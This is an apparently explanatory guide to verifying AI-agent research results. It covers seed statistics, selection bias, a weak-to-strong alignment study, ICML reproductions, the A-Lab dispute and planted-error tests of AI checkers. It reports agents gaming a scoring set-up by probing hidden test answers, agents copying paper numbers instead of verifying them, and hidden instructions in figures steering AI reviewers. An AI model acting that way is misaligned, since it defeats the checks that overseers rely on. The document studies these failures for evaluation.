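| One arm, full size, one seed | 5,000 | Whether that arm reaches its reported score |
| Both arms on one dataset, full size, one seed | 10,000 | Whether the gap between arms appears again |
| Both arms on one dataset, first tenth of training, one seed | 1,000 | Whether a gap opens early |
| All 12 runs with a tenth of the weights and data | 600 | Whether the method also helps small models |
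| One ablation on small models, one dataset, three seeds | 150 | Which part of the method causes the gain |

If the evaluator can afford to rerun only one arm, the usual training is often the better one to rerun, because the agent may have tuned it less carefully than its own method. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, describes a labmate who spent three months trying to improve on min-p sampling, a way of generating text from language models. The min-p paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025. The labmate found that, without controls on tuning, almost any sampling method could be made to look like the best.

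Repeating only the first part of training adds less evidence than it seems to. If the agent saved checkpoints, the evaluator can score the ones from a tenth of the way through training, at 10 GPU-hours each, to see whether the gap had appeared by then. Retraining to that point adds a result from a new seed, but it still can't show what happens later.

An ablation removes one part of a method and keeps the rest. Suppose the changed training penalizes false statements and filters the training data, and the paper attributes the gain to the penalty. The decisive ablation removes the penalty and keeps the filter. If the gain remains, the paper's explanation is wrong, even though its scores are genuine. After the 12 small runs, the evaluator has 180 GPU-hours left, enough for three small runs without the penalty.

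### How to read the outcome

Suppose the changed training really adds 3 points, and runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Both arms vary, so the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. By the usual convention, a gap counts as detected if chance alone would produce one that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Here that requires a gap of at least 4.2 points, so most single-seed repeats will fail to detect the true 3-point effect.

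With *n* seeds per arm, the standard deviation of the gap falls to 1.5 × √(2/*n*). The chance of detecting the effect is approximately

Φ(3 / (1.5 × √(2/*n*)) − 1.96),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

| Seeds per arm | Gap needed | Chance of detecting a 3-point effect | Cost with small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 29% | 100 GPU-hours |
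| 2 | 2.9 points | 52% | 200 GPU-hours |
| 3 | 2.4 points | 69% | 300 GPU-hours |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 81% | 400 GPU-hours |
| 6 | 1.7 points | 93% | 600 GPU-hours |

The 12 small runs include three seeds per arm on each dataset. If the method helps equally on both datasets, the evaluator can combine the results and get the statistical power of six seeds per arm.

These figures assume that the evaluator already knows how much runs vary. If they have to estimate the variation from the same six runs, the chance of detection with three seeds per arm drops from 69% to about 46%. The evaluator can get the variation between full-size runs from the agent's logs, but runs of small models may vary more or less.

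A failed repeat with one seed should barely change the evaluator's mind. Suppose they initially thought a 3-point effect and no effect were equally likely. A one-seed repeat fails 71% of the time if the effect is real and 95% of the time if it isn't, so after a failure the evaluator should still give the effect a 43% chance. After a failure with three seeds per arm, that chance would be 25%.

Reporting the measured gap with its uncertainty is more informative than writing "failed to replicate". A gap of 1 point from two single runs has a 95% range of about −3 to 5, which includes both no effect and the full 3 points. With one seed, only gaps above 4.2 points count as detected, so every success overstates a 3-point effect.

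More seeds help only with random variation. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, write a repeated measurement as

*Y* = *μ* + *D* + *ε*.

Here *μ* is the average score the experiment would give if run exactly as specified, *ε* is the random variation between runs, and *D* is a shift caused by doing something differently, such as using another version of the data. Averaging many runs reduces the effect of *ε* but does not change *D*. If the evaluator's data loader drops half the examples without raising an error, averaging over 20 seeds will give a precise estimate of the wrong score.

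Wang, Meng and colleagues had five people repeat each measurement independently, then checked whether a sixth run could plausibly have produced the published score. If the five scores have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the 95% interval is *m* ± 2.78 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5), and it always extends at least 1% of the mean on either side. For five repeats with a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval runs from 63.4 to 72.6. A published score of 71, 3 points above the mean, would fall within it.

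The people repeating the work had to choose their seeds before looking at any scores, and they could not keep adjusting the procedure until its results matched the paper's. An evaluator needs the same rules, because someone who keeps rerunning an experiment until it agrees with the original will eventually get a match.

### Why the best of many attempts looks too good

An agent can try far more methods than a human team, which makes luck a bigger problem. Suppose it tries 150 training changes, runs each one once, and reports the best. Even if all 150 are exactly as good as the usual training, the highest score will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best method would appear to gain roughly 4 points despite having no effect. Running three seeds for each method would reduce this bias to about 2.3 points, and it would also be smaller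 if some methods were better than others.

Rerunning the winning method with a new seed removes this bias. The luck that helped the method win does not carry over, so its new score is as likely to fall below its true average as above it. The evaluator has to set aside the original score, since averaging one old run with one new run would keep half of the bias. Rerunning ten finalists and reporting the best new score would introduce a smaller bias of the same kind.

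*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares two searches for intrinsic rewards, which are extra training signals that a learning program generates for itself. One search used a method called CMA-ES to concentrate on candidates similar to those that had already scored well, while the other picked candidates at random. With three seeds per training task, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random one 0.610.

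The researchers then tested the top three candidates from each search on ten fresh seeds per task. The scores of all three CMA-ES candidates fell, by between 0.096 and 0.179, and those of all three random-search candidates rose. The best random-search candidate now scored 0.632, ahead of the best CMA-ES candidate at 0.596. Selecting candidates by noisy scores would explain the falls, but it would not lead us to expect the rises. The researchers also used different fresh seeds for the two groups, which may account for some of the change.

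The same idea can be coded in many ways, so selecting for high scores can favor a lucky program as well as a lucky seed. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared programs selected for their high scores with fresh programs that implemented the same ideas. Across 31 classification tasks, the selected programs scored 0.38 accuracy points higher in one setting and 0.45 higher in another. Much of the difference could come from one task, since leaving out the most influential one reduces the figures to 0.20 and 0.14.

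That difference is modest, but it affects how an evaluator should design a repeat. Running the agent's own program with new seeds tests that program, while testing the underlying idea requires writing the code again. An analysis by Ning and colleagues suggests that, for a given amount of computing time, running several new programs once each gives a more precise answer than running one program with several seeds.

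### The April 2026 weak-to-strong study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for humans who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents greatly outperformed human researchers, and the team then tested the agents' best methods in other settings.

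The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The student is the strong model after training on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when trained on the correct labels instead. For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Each training run took less than two hours.

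Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, where the model has to pick the better of two replies. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The 0.97 comes from the kind of search that inflates scores. Agents could submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked, so the test set guided the search as well as measuring its result. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the best one, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions suppressed these tricks only when the limit was very low, such as ten submissions over hundreds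 of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up.

Tests on new data are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding datasets, changing only their settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was still about double the human baseline. The runner-up recovered 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. Wen and colleagues think this is because it relies on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much less accurate for code.

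New data doesn't expose every shortcut. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. In coding, agents grouped solutions by the model that had apparently written them and learned which groups tended to be correct. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting such patterns also did well on test questions outside the training distribution, because those questions contained the same patterns. An evaluator choosing a dataset for a repeat should look for one that was built in a different way, not just one with different questions.

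The last test was on Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure Anthropic trains its commercial models on. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. If the technical post is right, nobody has tried the 0.97 method at that scale.

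Wen and colleagues suspect a problem with their implementation of even the method they tried. The method needs the strong model's initial opinion of each pair of replies, which they obtained in only one simple way. In the notation of *ReproBridge*, the small gain may reflect a large *D*, or the method may exploit features of the small models and the chat dataset. One trial can't separate these explanations, so the result is a good reason not to assume that the method transfers, but weak evidence that it can't.

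### Repeating thousands of conference papers

A much larger effort covered ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The research site alphaXiv and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited people to use coding agents to reproduce the conference's papers between July 15 and August 2, 2026. An automated judge then assessed each attempt claim by claim.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 records of attempts to reproduce 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, and independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. Some apparent falsifications turned out to be mistakes by the reproducing teams.

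The 51% is a lenient measure because the leading participant's attempts covered about five claims per paper. Not all of the other 49% are failures. Many claims were inconclusive because materials were missing or the participant could run only a small test.

Under its scoring rules, Hugging Face gave two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, and one point for a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale or scope. A reproduction that replaced a commercial model with an open one of similar ability still counted as full, unless the model itself was the paper's contribution. This made many papers affordable to test, but some full reproductions may come from experiments on a different model from the paper's.

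*Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for participating agents, also required a table comparing each attempt's scope, hardware, computing time and cost with those of a full replication. Evaluators would do well to include a similar table. One participant reported on Hugging Face that an image-matching paper's main accuracy claim "does not reproduce at reduced scale". A reader who didn't know the scale could easily take that for a refutation.

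Two teams can test different parts of the same claim and reach opposite verdicts without either making an error. In a reply to ProCreations, the participant in second place, another user counted 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one attempt and falsified in another. One was a mathematical claim about a range of values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the claim failed there. The other team tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and found that it held. That team also saw a mismatch at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The test at 2/3 was more informative because the claim included that endpoint.

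An experiment's duration can matter in the same way. Abid lists, among other problems, counterexamples that appeared only late in a run, after shorter experiments had stopped. If a claim is about long-run behaviour, cutting the run to a tenth of its length may remove the only part that could refute it.

Other reproductions of ICML 2026 papers had very different success rates. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) describes a project by SAI, an organisation co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan. SAI completed reproductions of 105 of the papers chosen for oral presentation, but reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them. Common obstacles included code that would not run, missing files and public models that were no longer available. The median cost of a complete reproduction was about $8,900, and the cost exceeded $100,000 for 17 papers.

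By contrast, in *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues reproduced 70.3% of 1,463 results from 36 papers. For another 12.5%, the code ran but gave incompatible numbers. Faulty or missing materials blocked 12.7%, and limits on computing power and access blocked 4.4%. The 70.3% figure is higher partly because it counts individual results instead of whole papers, and because the team excluded papers without usable code. They also excluded four papers that needed too much compute, so their success rate may not apply to the expensive experiments that an evaluator most needs help with.

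### From small models to large ones

A repeat on small models tests a slightly different claim from the original. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on their small models, but they think such ideas might work on more capable ones. If the changed training in the truthfulness experiment has the model criticise its own answers, a model a tenth the size may be too weak to do this usefully, so the repeat could fail even if the original result were correct.

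Before using 600 GPU-hours, the evaluator can train one small model in the usual way, which takes 50 GPU-hours, and check whether it scores better than guessing on the truthfulness test. If it doesn't, the small-scale experiment may show no effect even if the method is good. Wen and colleagues took a similar precaution by choosing a weak model that performed better than chance on all their datasets.

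An effect can also shrink as models grow. For example, a method that corrects a weakness of small models has less to correct in a large one. Testing several sizes helps distinguish the two possibilities. If the original model has 7 billion weights, the 12 small runs use models with 700 million. Repeating all 12 runs with 350 million and 140 million weights, and proportionally less data, would take another 174 of the remaining 180 GPU-hours, leaving too few for the ablation.

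Here are two invented sets of results. The values in the last column are extrapolated from a straight line through the three gaps, plotted against the logarithm of model size.

| Gap with 140 million weights | Gap with 350 million | Gap with 700 million | Prediction for 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5.8 points |
| 5 points | 4 points | 3 points | 0.2 points |

An evaluator who tested only the 700-million-weight model would see a 3-point gain in both cases. Testing all three sizes would suggest in one case that the method matters more in large models, and in the other that it hardly matters at all.

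Such predictions are rough because the original model is ten times larger than the largest one in the repeat, while the three sizes tested span only a factor of five. If runs vary by 1.5 points at every size, the 95% range around each prediction extends nearly 5 points in either direction. The trend may also change between 700 million and 7 billion weights, for instance if a method starts to work only once a model can follow complicated instructions.

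More seeds would narrow the range, and each run at the smallest size takes only 2 GPU-hours. Testing a larger model narrows it further, because the prediction then requires less extrapolation. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested their agents' strongest methods directly on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original target, and the methods still worked. An evaluator with 780 GPU-hours can't do this for the truthfulness experiment. But a company that plans to use the method could train one larger pair of models before committing to it, and compare the gap between them with the gap predicted from the small models.

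## Checking laboratory results without repeating the laboratory work

An evaluator who can't afford a full training run can often learn something by training a smaller model. Laboratory work has fewer such shortcuts, because a tenth as many cells take just as long to grow.

Experiments also leave less to check than computations do. Anyone can copy a checkpoint and reload it many times, but a measurement may use up the sample, and the next batch of cells or powder will differ slightly from the last. Results depend on the instrument and on technique, such as how finely someone grinds a powder, and written protocols often omit these details. Even a provenance log showing that a robot added two grams of nickel oxide doesn't prove that the jar contained nickel oxide.

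Robotic laboratories make record-keeping easier, because a computer issues the instructions. Ding and colleagues note that the "Robot Scientist" systems, which began running yeast experiments two decades ago, logged their hypotheses and where their data came from in machine-readable form.

### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

Suppose an agent directs a robotic laboratory to test 200 compounds on a bacterium and reports that ten of them slow its growth. The evaluator can't repeat the whole screen but can check the report in several other ways.

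The easiest check is to ask for the raw instrument data. Here that means the cloudiness of every sample at every time point, rather than a chart of percentage reductions. Raw files can reveal readings that the agent excluded, sensors that reached their limit, and curves copied from one sample to another. The instrument has already produced these files, so the laboratory only has to keep them.

Next, someone other than the agent can reanalyse the raw data. Ding and colleagues give a reason not to leave this to the agent: the developers of ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

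The new analyst should ask what else could have produced the data. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn against looking only for evidence that supports the hoped-for result. A chemist who mixes elements X, Y and Z to make the compound XYZ should also test whether simpler compounds, leftover ingredients or contaminants explain the measurements.

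Re-analysis is getting faster. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's unformatted files for two kinds of chemical analysis. Claude interpreted one set in 23 minutes and the other in 19.

If the laboratory kept part of each sample, another laboratory can measure it by a second method. A second instrument of the same type would reveal bad calibration, but a different technique may also distinguish substances that look identical under the first technique. In the invented screen, chemical analysis could confirm that each vial contains the compound on its label. Mixtures are harder to identify because, as Leeman and colleagues point out, most methods of measuring a material's composition average over the sample, so a mixture of two known compounds can look like the intended new one.

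The evaluator must plan blind controls before the experiment starts. These are samples with known answers, hidden among the real ones under coded labels that neither the agent nor the laboratory can decode. In the screen, they could be compounds known to be inactive. If the laboratory flags none of 20 such controls, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 14%. With 59 controls, the limit falls to 5%, by the same arithmetic as for sampling claims. But a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false hits among 200 inactive compounds, which is as many as the agent reported. Ruling out a rate that high would take many more controls.

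It makes more sense to retest the ten hits. This check comes last and is usually the most expensive. A second laboratory uses fresh materials to repeat the one experiment that the conclusion most depends on. If all ten hits were random false alarms at a 5% rate, the chance that three or more would slow growth again is about 1%. A failed retest is harder to interpret, because the second laboratory may have done something differently.

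### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute over an autonomous laboratory centered on the second of these checks, re-analysis. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products. Software then determined whether each attempt had worked and, if not, chose another recipe.

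The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, so a powder produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. In Rietveld refinement, software calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good fit doesn't prove that the structure is right, because different structures can produce the same pattern.

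Leeman and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, re-examined the published patterns using the plots in the paper's supplement, without making new samples. Their software had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the data by adding the plotted errors back to the fitted curve. They acknowledge that the reconstructed data were poorer than the original, a problem the raw files would have avoided.

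The A-Lab classified 36 syntheses as full successes, including two that needed human help. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of them, and many had more than one.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
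| The identification is correct, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how two metals share the positions in a crystal. They can alternate in a fixed pattern (an ordered structure) or occupy the positions at random (a disordered one). The Materials Project, the database that supplied the A-Lab's targets, contains only ordered structures, so a target could look new even if chemists had known its disordered version for decades.

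Mg₃NiO₄ is a good example. The predicted, ordered version should produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. The spacing of the atoms suggests what the A-Lab made instead. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix freely, and the size of the crystal's repeating unit changes roughly in proportion to the share of nickel. That size is 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide, 4.1718 for pure nickel oxide and 4.20311 for the A-Lab's product, so the share of nickel is

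(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26.

Mg₃NiO₄ has one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, which makes nickel's share of the metal atoms 0.25. So the A-Lab had combined the right ingredients in the right proportions, but it had made a disordered mixture that chemists had already studied for years.

X-ray diffraction could not resolve every case. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of one lead-tin-antimony oxide have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's measurements with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide, and they preferred that simpler explanation. Proving that the ordered version was present would have required a different technique. The A-Lab makes several grams of each powder, enough to set some aside for such a test.

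The critics concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-wrote the A-Lab paper, had already replied in December 2023 to an earlier version of the criticism posted on X. Chemistry World reports that Ceder provided more data to argue that the laboratory had made the compounds it reported. He accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

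More than two years after the original paper, Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* (2026). It states that "novel" was meant to describe materials new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The team also refitted the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis, which confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. The team removed another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

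The paper's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the reported success rate is now 63% instead of 71%. The copy of the corrected paper on PubMed Central still has a one-sentence summary that credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds, so a hurried reader could easily miss the correction.

Both sides arrived at the number 36 by coincidence. Leeman and colleagues examined 36 syntheses that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, while the correction counts the targets that the A-Lab made, sometimes along with large amounts of other products. The corrected paper also accepts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the most common problem in the table no longer counts as a failure. It uses new fits, whereas the critics judged the original ones. Szymanski and colleagues say that, for each of the 36, they could fit the data satisfactorily only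 by including the target.

The correction therefore defends the claim that the A-Lab can usually make its target materials, but drops the claim that its products were new to science. The paper is still useful to someone who wants an automated way to make known types of powder, but it offers little to someone looking for new materials. Re-analysis was enough to establish this, although the four inconclusive compounds need a measurement other than X-ray diffraction.

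### What prevents a repeat in another laboratory

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, the largest attempt to repeat laboratory work done by humans, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) explain why so few were completed in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. The project suggests that the obstacles begin well before the experiments start.

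Missing information caused much of the trouble. The data needed to plan a repeat, such as the size and spread of the original effect, were public for only four of the 193 experiments. The team asked the original authors for the rest, but could not get the data for 68% of the experiments. None of the papers described an experiment in enough detail to repeat it without help, and for 32% of experiments the authors were not at all helpful or did not reply.

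Although reviewers had approved the protocols beforehand, 67% needed changes once the experiments began, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. Effects in the completed experiments were usually much weaker than in the original papers, with a median effect size 85% below the original median, according to a companion paper.

An AI agent could remove many of the early obstacles by saving every measurement and instruction as it works, and an evaluator can require these records before accepting the result. Better records would help less with cells that behave differently in a new laboratory. An evaluator who plans to have one experiment repeated should therefore ask the second laboratory to review the protocol before the agent's materials run out, and budget for changes.

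### The enzyme system that Claude found

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic calls the system ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. ART includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Next to the enzyme's gene are a partner gene of unknown function and an array of repeated DNA that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

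In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes how agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input. They found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for humans to review. One agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme.

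An evaluator can check the results of that search without repeating any of it. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that each repeated unit is about 200 DNA letters long, and an array has 3 to 21 copies. The longest arrays are therefore about 4,200 letters long, and a biologist with the sequences could check one in an afternoon. Other claims about ART need different evidence.

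| Claim | Evidence so far | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The enzyme gene, partner gene and array occur side by side | DNA sequences | Read the same sequences |
| The system was previously undescribed | Comparison with known systems and a literature search | Repeat the comparison and ask specialists |
| Phages make a lot of RNA from the array | Published data from one phage, in which it reached 8% of the phage's RNA | Re-analyse the published data |
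| The array produces a set of distinct short RNAs | The published data and Anthropic's laboratory tests | Examine the raw data or repeat the test |
| The enzyme is active and works on these RNAs | None yet | New laboratory experiments |
| ART could become a tool for editing DNA | Resemblance to systems that cut, copy or paste DNA | Further experiments, once its function is known |

The checks in the first three rows need only a computer and a few conversations with specialists. They establish that ART exists and that at least one phage uses the array for something, since a virus is unlikely to make so much RNA for no reason, but they don't establish what the array is for. Similar genes often have similar functions, though this is only a reason to run an experiment. The obvious one is to mix the purified enzyme with the short RNAs and look for DNA copies, with a disabled version of the enzyme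 as a control.

Anthropic has been fairly careful about this distinction. The summary of its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the system's function as unknown after a late-October update. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work, and that the short RNAs' targets and the partner protein's role still need testing. The article also quotes Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, who found the result exciting and worth studying further, but his opinion of its promise doesn't replace any of the missing experiments.

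Laboratory work can't show whether Claude made the discovery independently. Yoon and colleagues base their account on transcripts of the agents' sessions. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen scientist, whose team had shared its research with Claude, says the finding matches the team's work.

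An evaluator would also learn little from confirming ART about how reliable the agents are in general. To judge that, they would want to know what happened to the other reports the agents filed.

### Protein designs and written reports

Protein design gives a clearer success rate, because a laboratory can test many designs in the same way. The agent has to finish each design before anyone makes the protein, so it can't adjust its prediction after seeing the result. According to eWeek, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model designed proteins to attach to RBX1, a regulatory protein, and 40% of them did so in the laboratory. Human entrants in an earlier competition run by Adaptyv Bio, a protein-testing company, had a success rate of 3.7%.

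These figures are Anthropic's and come from two separate events, so some of the gap may reflect better design software or a different way of choosing designs to test. Adaptyv Bio concludes from its own case study that Claude is at least expert-level at using protein design tools, but also says AI can't yet cure all diseases. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a drug.

A 40% success rate is still very useful if testing is affordable. If each design has an independent 40% chance of working, a client who orders five has a 92% chance of getting at least one that works. A client who relies on a single untested design has a 60% chance of getting one that fails.

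Robin, a research agent from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed in 2025 that ripasudil, an existing eye drug, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Human scientists ran the cell experiments it suggested. Ding and colleagues count Robin among the systems whose candidates have been tested in a laboratory, and they consider such a test stronger evidence than a check made only in software. But cell experiments can show only that the drug affects a process thought to matter in the disease, and a clinical trial would be needed to find out whether it helps patients.

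A long scientific report contains many claims that nobody will test in the laboratory. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), independent scientists assessed 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, an AI system that analyses datasets and reads the literature. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. This last figure is rough because it is based on only 19 statements. Still, it is a good reason to check an agent's interpretations first, especially since the A-Lab's most serious error was also in interpretation.

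## Testing the AI systems that do the checking

FactReview, FabScore and VeriLoop all use AI models for some of their checks, and an evaluator facing thousands of claims will probably use them too. If an AI checker finds nothing wrong with a report, either the report is sound or the checker missed its faults. The evaluator therefore needs to know what share of real errors the checker finds and what share of the errors it flags are real. Measuring both costs far less than a training run.

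### Planting errors

To find out what a checker misses, the evaluator can plant known errors in a copy of a report and its files, then count how many the checker finds. In the truthfulness experiment, the planted errors might include a score raised from 64 to 71, a configuration file that ends one arm's training early, and a missing run. The evaluator should list every change, so that none of them ends up in the real record.

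If the checker finds all 20 planted errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true detection rate is above 86%, because a checker with a rate of 86% would find all 20 only about 5% of the time.

| Planted errors found | True detection rate is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 65% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

These limits apply only to errors like the planted ones. If the 20 errors include five each of four kinds, a perfect score shows only that the checker finds more than 55% of any one kind.

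Artificial errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. When Yang and colleagues tested VeriLoop, Claude Sonnet found all five artificial defects but missed one of the two natural ones. One missed bug proves little, but such a gap is plausible because a checker can catch a number changed only in the paper by comparing it with the log, whereas a bug in the scoring script affects both. To plant such a bug, the evaluator has to edit the script, rescore the saved answers and update the paper to match. Planting a bug in the training code requires training again, so it makes sense to use small models.

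Planted errors can test scoring programs too. *Veritas* (2026) examines the official scoring programs of several benchmarks, including DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks that each come with a correct fix. On 36 of 106 tasks, the program gave full marks to a copy of the correct fix with one piece removed. Another program, for a gene-expression task, calculated precision over the true genes only, so an agent could name any number of wrong genes without losing marks.

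Some tests should imitate an author who wants to fool the checker. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, points to cases collected by Retraction Watch in which hidden instructions in published figures could steer AI reviewers. The evaluator can hide a similar instruction in a test report. Another useful test is to remove the data behind a result and see whether the checker reports that it can't verify the number. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, cite a benchmark in which agents sometimes copied the number from the paper instead.

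A checker that scores well before deployment may become less reliable if the research agent can learn from its verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of training in which a checker rewards a model for correct answers. The harm from the checker's errors depended less on how often they occurred than on whether the model could find and repeatedly exploit them. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while exploitable errors made the model's progress stall or collapse.

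Retries can let false claims through even without training. Suppose a checker catches a certain false claim 90% of the time and each verdict is independent. An agent that submits the claim ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. The evaluator should therefore limit resubmissions and log them all.

### Detection rates for one error and for several

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) used planted errors to compare 80 set-ups of AI checkers. The researchers' project had used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or law, and they could not afford to have people review every paper.

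Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott began by writing a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which defines the errors that a checker of such papers should be able to find. Suppose a paper states that it used panel data from the US Census Bureau, ran a particular kind of regression and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A good checker should notice if any of those statements is false. Using the same codebook for every model makes the comparison fair, but the results don't cover errors that the codebook leaves out. The published results use version 0.92, and the researchers expect to keep revising it.

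Detection improved quickly. The first reasoning models, from about 18 months before the study, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year, and groups of mostly open-weight models were good value.

The 99% figure comes from papers with one planted error each, and checkers found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained more than one. This matters for AI-written research because the Agents4Science submissions in which FabScore found fabrication averaged 27 fabricated claims each. A checker may stop looking once it has found one convincing fault. If so, the evaluator could correct each fault and rerun the checker until it finds nothing new, though this remedy would need to be tested.

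The 99% detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of accusations that are true, for Codex 5.5, which had the best detection rate when they chose it. An evaluator can't combine one model's detection rate with another's precision.

The models' confidence scores were also too poorly calibrated to show which papers a person could safely skip, so it is safer to have a person check a random sample of the reports that passed.

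### Estimating the errors that two checkers missed

Planted errors are artificial, but two checkers working separately on the same report can provide an estimate based on its real errors. Suppose checker A finds 20 errors, checker B finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. Checker A found 12 of B's 15 errors, or 80%. If A also found 80% of all the errors, the total is 20 / 0.8 = 25. In general,

estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both.

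Together the checkers found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors, so an estimated two remain. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 23 to about 28.

The calculation assumes that A is no more likely to find an error that B found than any other error. In practice, some errors are obvious to both checkers and others are invisible to both, so the estimate is too low. If the report contains another ten errors that neither checker can recognise, the lists stay the same and the formula still gives 25, although the true total is 35.

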